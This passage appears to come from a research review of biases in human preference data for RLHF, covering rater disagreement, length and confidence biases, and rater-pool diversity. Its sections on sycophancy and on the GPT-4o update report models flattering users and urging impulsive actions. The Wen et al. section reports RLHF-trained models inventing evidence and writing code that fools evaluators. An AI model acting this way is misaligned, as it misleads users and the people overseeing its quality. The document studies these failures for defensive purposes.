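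Before adjudication, each expert should write down a reason for their rating, so that the most senior or confident person does not steer the discussion. The panel should be free to record a case as unresolved, and the developer should keep the original ratings. Afterwards, the experts can rate new answers alone. If they now agree more often, the discussion probably gave them a shared rule. If they don't, they may only have compromised on the cases they discussed. A tie-breaking vote like the one in MedQADE takes less work, but it shows only which side has more votes.

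If experts belong to recognisable schools of thought, the developer can record each rater's school alongside the rating. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to state their outlook before they start. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians who put safety first, while a service that helps people practise coping skills might prefer those who stress engagement. The choice is harder for a general assistant, because nobody can know in advance which kind of user it will serve. The approach also needs several experts from each school. For example, three schools with three clinicians each would require nine ratings per answer. Recording the school is worthwhile only if experts agree more within schools than between them. The three outlooks in the psychiatrist study emerged from interviews held after the scoring, so outlooks stated beforehand may not predict ratings.

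Lawyers have a simpler way to record a known dispute. Some of the model answers in LEXam mark a point with a plus if the student must affirm it, a minus if the student must deny it, and both signs if either position is acceptable when well argued. One answer, about whether a Swiss statute governs an arbitration clause, marks several points as disputed and gives the result under the Federal Supreme Court's view. With a rubric like this, an AI grader can give credit for sound reasoning on either side, and no extra ratings are needed once an expert has identified the dispute.

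When disagreements remain, the developer should keep every expert's rating rather than an average, so that it can decide later how to train on them. The disagreement can also guide how cautiously the finished model behaves. Jafari and colleagues suggest more conservative behaviour or human review for topics on which experts diverge, such as suicide and psychosis. This is feasible for whole topics but much harder for individual answers. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would split physicians. Their best model using features such as length and wording ranked a split case above an agreed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

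## Detecting and correcting biases that most raters share

A bias that most raters share is hard to notice because it makes them agree more, whereas disagreement among experts shows the developer that something needs explaining. The reward model then learns the shared bias as if it were quality.

### Why more raters do not help

Suppose raters compare a correct but plain answer with a wrong but polished one. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the pool grows. If the polish lowers that chance to 40%, adding raters makes the vote less accurate.

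| Raters per pair | Majority is right if each rater has a 60% chance | Majority is right if each rater has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Much smaller leans can matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for the effect:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

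Here p₀ is the share of votes an answer would get without the bias, f is the fraction of ratings the bias affects, and δ is how far it moves them. If two answers are equally good and a bias adds 15 percentage points to a fifth of the ratings, the favoured answer gets 53% of the votes, which gives a reward gap of only 0.12. But if training reached its ideal end point, a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would turn that gap into odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of that answer, and InstructGPT's weight of 0.02 would turn it into odds of about 400 to 1.

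More ratings make a preference easier to detect. The margin of error on that 53% is about ten points with 100 ratings and one point with 10,000. Even with 10,000 ratings, the developer can't tell whether the extra three points come from a bias or from a real difference in quality. To find out, someone has to change one feature of an answer while holding its quality fixed, or use an outside check such as planted errors.

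### Length and formatting

Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but checking its content takes work. Long answers also tend to contain more useful information, so some preference for them is reasonable. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. The preference becomes a bias when raters choose a longer answer that contains no more useful information.

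The bias in ratings is often small, but training can make it much larger. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers.

Length and quality are hard to separate. In the comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore have been more accurate than the human raters, who picked the better answer 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed which answer was longer and had returning raters judge the same pairs again. This still does not isolate the effect of length, because changing an answer's length can also change its quality.

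A developer can start by counting surface features of the answers, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does with characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. If preferred answers have more of these than rejected ones, and the reward rises with them, there may be a bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a cleaner test that holds correctness fixed, comparing terse and wordy correct solutions to school mathematics problems. One older reward model favoured the wordy solutions, while some newer ones penalised them, so a developer should check for bias in either direction. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test built from real votes in which people preferred the shorter or plainer answer. A reward model that rewards length for its own sake will do badly on those pairs.

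### Confident tone

People tend to believe a statement more when the speaker sounds sure of it. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
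|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers marked more errors in cautious answers than in confident ones, but the cautious answers contained fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers marked errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in confident answers, and at more than half of that rate in cautious answers.

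The researchers told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid 60 pence per pair, and the median worker earned a little over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers' own figures come from no more than about 60 answers in each tone, so the 24.6% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Neither problem with their figures is likely to explain a gap this large.

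Assertiveness ratings also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though this may be because better answers sounded more assured. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more confident, but the models also differed in many other ways.

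To detect the bias, a developer can check a sample of answers for errors and sort them by tone. If raters report fewer errors in the more confident answers, but the true error rate is no lower, they are trusting the tone. Researchers now test reward models for the same weakness. JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks that *BiasReducer* uses, has separate subsets for assertiveness and appeals to authority.

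### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. A rater may find an agreeable answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the founding study of how raters contribute to sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using those features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features,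 though not always the most predictive, and raters also favored truthful answers.

That is a modest lean, yet the assistants of the time were very sycophantic. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training could amplify such a lean. They prove that light training makes a model more sycophantic whenever agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. They also took questions in which the user stated a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers earned the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger samples, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

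The strength of raters' preferences matters here as well as their direction, so a simple count of wins can wrongly predict which kind of answer the reward model will score higher. Suppose agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds, which determines the reward gap, is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher reward on average.

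Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, have since questioned how much raters are to blame for sycophancy. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they had an AI grader judge the user's claim and how each answer responded to it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

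| User's claim | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the first and third datasets, but in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, the largest gap they report is for invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, since the datasets also differ in prompts, models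 and instructions. The gaps are also raw differences, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were better in other ways.

Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also shift their answers towards claims from sources other than the user, especially sources presented as reliable. It argues that models give too much weight to whatever they read in a conversation. If so, correcting the ratings would remove only part of the sycophancy.

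If raters prefer responses that agree with the user whether or not the user is right, that is a sign they are rewarding flattery. To detect this, a developer has to sort the comparison pairs by whether the user's claim is correct, because an overall average mixes deserved agreement with flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of sycophancy is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

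The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

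Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' approval. This was a weak check because the new reward also relied on user approval, so if that approval favoured flattery in training, it would favour it in the trial too.

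The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report how much the thumbs data contributed on its own. The votes also came from users, not paid raters, so the episode is good evidence of the danger in user feedback but weaker evidence about rater pools. Research also suggests that users like being flattered. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI that gave them again.

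### Fluent but wrong answers

A model trained on human approval can win it by being right or by making its errors hard to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training encourages the second. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, and had people judge the models' output before and after training. The answers were judged by 35 people from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per answer. The programs were judged by ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

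| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before. The raters hadn't become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas before it had often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tried. Developers can recognise this failure when approval rises but independently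 checked accuracy doesn't. Reading a few samples may not reveal it, because developers can be fooled too.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the reading experiment. The code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable for the model in training. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original team replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation.

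For their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the study's three settings and did not repeat the work with human raters. They also found less severe cuts in the programming task. The finding that people approved many more wrong answers after a model had learned to be persuasive still stands. It is much less certain whether ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because the model in this experiment could rarely have earned its reward by answering correctly.

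### Measuring what a reward model has absorbed

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, offer a way to measure several of these biases at once. GPT-4 Turbo marked the answers in Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets of training. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores from an open reward model:

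reward = effect of the prompt + sum of (imprint × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not, so its imprint is the number of points it adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. Training on Anthropic's data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the direction the developers wanted, but the reward model still added points for eloquence.

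After training, the reward model preferred the same answer as the human rater in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Revel and colleagues call the other 26% "alignment resistance", but some of these disagreements probably reflect poor ratings. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the rater both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where it agreed both times. However, the two language models may also share a bias of their own.

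A developer can repeat this audit after each round of training and investigate any spoiler whose imprint grows. The method finds only features that someone thought to list, and it depends on the AI marking them accurately. The reward model in the study was also small, with 435 million parameters.

### Distressing work as a possible cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that rating work itself could create a shared bias. Raters who spend long periods reading about abuse, self-harm or violence might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. The preferences of people who work for the same vendor under the same pressure might shift together. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the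 average shift unchanged but makes it harder to measure.

This hypothesis is still untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and the paper offers no direct evidence that strain changes which answers raters prefer. Its most direct prediction is that raters prefer unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content. Only someone with the companies' records could check this. Outsiders can test the other four predictions on public models. For example, they can check whether the comforting style appears mainly on prompts about distress, although a company might have designed its model to behave that way.

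A company could run a more decisive test by randomly assigning raters to a distressing or an ordinary batch and then giving everyone the same pairs to compare. If the two groups made similar choices, that would be evidence against a short-term effect, but not against one that builds up over months. Whatever the result, the raters' own well-being is a good reason to limit their exposure to distressing material.

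### Changing the rating task

Scoring accuracy and style separately does not eliminate the influence of style on raters. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked factual errors separately, but tone still swayed them. When the researchers substituted an answer to a different prompt, raters marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, as if an irrelevant answer must also be inaccurate.

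Separate scores reveal problems that an overall score obscures. In the same study, factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did. It is probably best to have different people score accuracy and style, so that an impression of one can't affect the other. This costs more, and raters already earned twice as much for checking a pair for errors as for giving overall scores. A checklist can also create a new bias. Raters who had looked for the listed errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so a fault missing from the list may receive too little attention.

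Raters need time to check sources as well as an instruction to do so. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes and could see the passage on screen, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take around fifteen minutes to read. More time would probably have helped, because other people without a time limit had already established the correct answers, but the study did not vary the limit. For raters earning $20 an hour, raising the limit from three minutes to fifteen would increase the cost of a rating from $1 to $5, so a fixed budget would buy a fifth as many ratings.

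A developer can ask raters to paste in the passage that supports their verdict, which shows that they looked. This may favour claims that are easy to look up, and quotations can mislead. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' study picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, so raters should also look for evidence against an answer. The reward model needs the source as well. Without it, a reward model can learn only what correct answers tend to sound like, and careful ratings are largely wasted. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the faults that caused missing text but kept their newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

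AI-written critiques could cheaply point raters to errors. Wen and colleagues list several projects that tried such help but note that most did not test it on subtle, misleading errors. Raters may also defer to a mistaken critique, as some doctors did with AI diagnoses, and the critic may have biases of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI graders whose rubrics stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a critic told to be supportive may miss flattery.

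### Changing the data or the reward

Other corrections change how training uses the raters' choices. To counter a preference for longer answers, a developer can sample the data so that the longer answer wins about half the time, as *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does in part. If the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs, this means discarding 20 of those 60. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where raters favoured a longer answer. Balancing only the prompts that don't call for detail therefore makes more sense.

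For sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend sorting the data by the validity of users' claims and adjusting the weight of the groups in which raters reward bad agreement. A person or an AI grader has to decide which claims are valid, and any mistakes will affect the weights.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust the weight of each comparison separately. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and the comparison receives this weight:

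w = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

The weight falls to one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how steeply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. Three biased choices then have a combined weight of about 0.15, compared with 0.95 for one sound choice. The estimate depends on the answer chosen as well as the prompt, so a rater who avoids an obvious trap keeps nearly full weight.

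The researchers tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first piece of information. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased option as preferred in a set share of cases, and used no human ratings. Before this training, the model chose the best option 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices for each sound one | Best option chosen, equal weights | Best option chosen, adjusted weights |
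|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal weights, a three-to-one majority for the biased option almost eliminated the best option, roughly as the arithmetic of RLHF predicts. The adjusted weights prevented this, and accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness did not fall significantly. A second dataset had only 21 test questions, too few to show a clear gain over the untrained model.

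The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with equal weights, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge's task was also easy, because it had to pick the more biased of two options when one of them was the best available, which is close to picking the right answer. The method may have worked partly by replacing the ratings with the judge's own choices.

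The method needs only an AI judgement per comparison and, in the larger test, 20 labelled examples of each bias. Its main risk is that the judge will mistake a sincere difference of values for a bias and give it less weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and say that they apply the method only where psychologists have documented less rational choices. They did not test it on real raters or on free-text answers, where length and flattery have most of their effect.

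A developer can also correct the reward after training the reward model. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, and λ is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible while meeting that condition, but they did not test the correction. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The correction requires no new ratings, but it does require a reliable detector of false beliefs and of agreement with them. If the detector classifies a true belief as false, the model will learn to contradict users who are right. The model may also learn to endorse false beliefs through selective framing that the detector misses.

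Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several overlapping cues to quality, so suppressing one shifts training pressure to the others. If longer answers no longer earn a higher reward, the model may use more bold text or a more confident tone instead. After any correction, developers should therefore retest for all known biases and recheck accuracy on answers whose correctness doesn't depend on the raters.

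## Building a rater pool that covers different groups

Some shared biases exist only because the raters come mostly from one group. This perspective bias can change a trained model a great deal.

Suppose a model's users come equally from two groups. In one group 80% prefer answer A to answer B, and in the other 30% do, so 55% of all users prefer A. If 90% of the raters come from the first group, A gets 75% of the votes. If training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 reached its optimum, the model would favour A by about 59,000 to 1. With a rater pool split equally between the groups, the odds would be about 7 to 1.

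In practice, rater pools have often been very narrow, like the early ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Raters sometimes work for the developer, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Large pools can also be unbalanced. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to one dataset in 35 languages, but half of the material was in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish.

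### Whose views reward models carry

Early evidence came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put questions from American opinion polls to language models and measured how closely the models' answers matched those of different demographic groups. Such studies have consistently found social and political leanings in models, but a model may refuse to answer a poll question or change its answer when the wording changes.

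Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided that difficulty by testing seven open reward models, which only have to score each possible answer. The study turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 poll questions:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of percentages / largest possible distance)

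A value of 1 is a perfect match. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising because the known rater pools were highly educated.

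The method may partly explain this surprising result. A reward model that barely distinguishes the options produces nearly even percentages, which will be closest to the answers of the most divided groups. The seven models could therefore rank the groups in a similar order without having learned any group's opinions. The models also date from around 2023.

A reward model's values come from its base model as well as its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models while controlling for the preference data, and found that they kept the base models' value differences. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found nearly identical gaps between demographic groups in models from different organisations. The models were no closer to the largest group in the rater pool, which had 169 members, than to the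 others. The study suggests that the gaps may have a common cause in pretraining, which more diverse raters alone probably would not remove. These results imply a limit to what a better rater pool can achieve, but they don't measure the effect of improving the pool, and the first study held the ratings constant by design.

### DICES and PRISM

Two datasets set the pattern for diverse rater pools, one by studying a few groups intensively and the other by recruiting very widely.

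*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that planned to use equal numbers of American raters from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Every rater judged all the conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most such projects.

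Because all the raters rated the same material, differences between groups cannot come from differences in what they rated. But the groups were small. Of the 104 raters, 13 were multiracial and fell outside the original design, so its 12 groups averaged fewer than eight members. Nearly half of the pool belonged to Generation Z. The findings also depended on how agreement was measured. Latino raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and white raters did on two others.

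*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) took the broader approach, recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Its British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described themselves and how they thought an AI should behave, then held up to six conversations, some on neutral topics and others about their values or a controversy. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations. Paying such a broad pool can be cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which came to roughly £16,000 in total.

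The models' ranking depended on who scored them. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's choice of rater pool by drawing samples of participants, letting each sample pick its favourite model, and calculating how well that model suited other people. Smaller samples picked a poor model more often. Samples of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited Americans as a whole less well than those picked by representative samples. Samples of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than those picked by 100 representative Americans, but suited non-white Americans less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction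 would therefore have preferred the all-white pool. No model suited everyone, and Americans chose the most popular one 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

### Choosing the population and the traits

In their position paper, Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They advise developers to define the target population, set quotas for groups within it, recruit through several channels to reach people a single platform would miss, and weight the ratings afterwards to correct for remaining gaps.

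The target population might be a country's adults, as in PRISM's British and American samples, or people who already use AI. Current users are a reasonable target for a product that serves them, but sampling only them leaves out people who avoid the model because it suits them badly. It also leaves out people who never use the model but are affected by its answers, such as employees whose manager asks it for advice.

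Most projects balance age, gender and ethnicity, though researchers disagree about how well these traits predict ratings. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group, and Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points lower. Women's and men's scores hardly differed.

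In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed those ratings with a model that accounted for each rater's personal strictness. No trait then had a clear effect on its own, either in those ratings or in a hate speech dataset. The correction matters because each person rated about 50 comments. If a pool has only a dozen members of some group, two or three lenient people can make the group look lenient, and their many ratings make the finding look certain. Traits did matter in combination with the text. For example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Attitudes, such as whether a rater considers hate speech a problem, also strongly influenced scores. The method shrinks small effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest differences between groups.

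Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict individual ratings on five tasks, one of which used DICES. Telling the model which rater gave each rating improved its predictions considerably. For raters the model had not seen before, adding their age, gender, race and education helped almost not at all. By contrast, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and that combining it with the raters' survey answers raised the improvement to 22%.

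A trait can matter for training even if it predicts individual raters' preferences poorly. Suppose 65% of one group and 55% of another prefer answer A. The best guess for any rater is A, so knowing their group doesn't improve the guess. But the reward gap between the answers is 0.62 for the first group and 0.20 for the second, so a fully trained model would favor A by odds of about 490 to 1 for the first and 7 to 1 for the second. It makes sense to balance the pool on basic traits, but also to record raters' attitudes relevant to the task and use the pilot to find out which attitudes predict differences in their ratings.

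### Equal or proportional shares

A pool that mirrors the population gives the best estimate of overall opinion but only a rough estimate for small groups. If 300 raters include 30 members of a group that makes up 10% of the population, the margin of error on that group's preferences is about 18 percentage points. Recruiting 150 members of the group and 150 other people instead reduces it to eight points.

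The developer can then weight the two halves back to 10% and 90% to estimate overall opinion, but the margin of error rises from 5.7 points to about 7.2. That is usually acceptable if the developer wants to know whether a small group differs. Equal splits soon become impractical with more groups, because dividing the same 300 people among 12 groups leaves 25 in each.

### How many raters judge each answer

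Recruiting a representative pool doesn't ensure that someone from each group rates every answer. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the pool and three random raters judge each answer. The chance that at least one rater belongs to the group is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The chance that at least two do, giving the group a majority, is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

| Raters per answer | At least one member of the group | Members form a majority |
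|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the rater pool and its members disagree with everyone else. With one rater per question, the group's preference decides 10% of the labels. With a majority vote among three raters, it decides only 2.8%, even though the three are more likely to include a group member. Recruiting a representative pool and then taking a majority vote therefore gives the group almost no say on the questions where it differs most. The group has more influence when the other raters are split. If they divide evenly between responses A and B and the whole group prefers B, then B gets 55% of the votes and wins 57% of the three-person decisions.

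A developer can instead assign raters by group, for example three members of the group and three other people for each answer, and store the two sets of votes separately. This costs twice as much as collecting three ratings per answer, so it may be affordable only for a sample of answers or for prompts that people are likely to disagree about. How much it helps depends on how the developer uses the votes, for example to train separate models on different groups' ratings.

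Unequal numbers of raters can also distort comparisons between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) measured how closely AI judges matched different groups in data where many items had only one Black or Asian rater. Matching a single rating is harder than matching the spread of five ratings. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each item, the gaps between groups shrank substantially for base models, and a few reversed. For models trained to follow instructions, the gaps between racial groups shrank but persisted.

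### Languages

PRISM recruited only English speakers, and English speakers in Brazil or India are unlikely to be typical of their countries. Translating the prompts helps, but quality control can still require raters to know English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Meta later built in five languages. Raters still had to read instructions and explain their choices in English so that the company managing them could check the work. The researchers warn that the results may not represent places where people speak no English. Hiring reviewers who read each language would remove the English requirement, but it would add to the cost.

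### Which answers the raters see

Even a perfectly balanced rater pool cannot reveal a preference that none of the candidate answers satisfies. Meta's researchers give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, religious raters can only choose the best written, and the dataset will show them agreeing with the secular raters.

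Zhang and colleagues compared people with models to see how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, one for each end of a scale of values and one for the middle. The fourth was Llama 3.3's ordinary answer.

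Most of the prompts used one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

People differed widely within every country. Most averaged near the middle, but many fell in each of the four corners of the two scales. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

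The study's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure measures overlap between two sets of scores, so it doesn't mean the other 59% disliked the answers. The main analysis left out cases where people chose Llama's ordinary answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are.

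Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling one or more models independently. In the study, sets of four answers sampled this way from one model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these rates. If every answer is equally likely to be traditional, the 15% rate means each answer has about a 4% chance, and reaching 60% would take 23 answers per prompt.

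Zhang and colleagues recommend "negatively correlated" sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

The researchers also tested whether this helps training. They had GPT-4o simulate a rater who always preferred the answer closer to one chosen value, using PRISM's prompts, and trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the larger model beat its original version on that value after direct preference optimisation. A result of 50% means the training had no effect.

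| Preferred value | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
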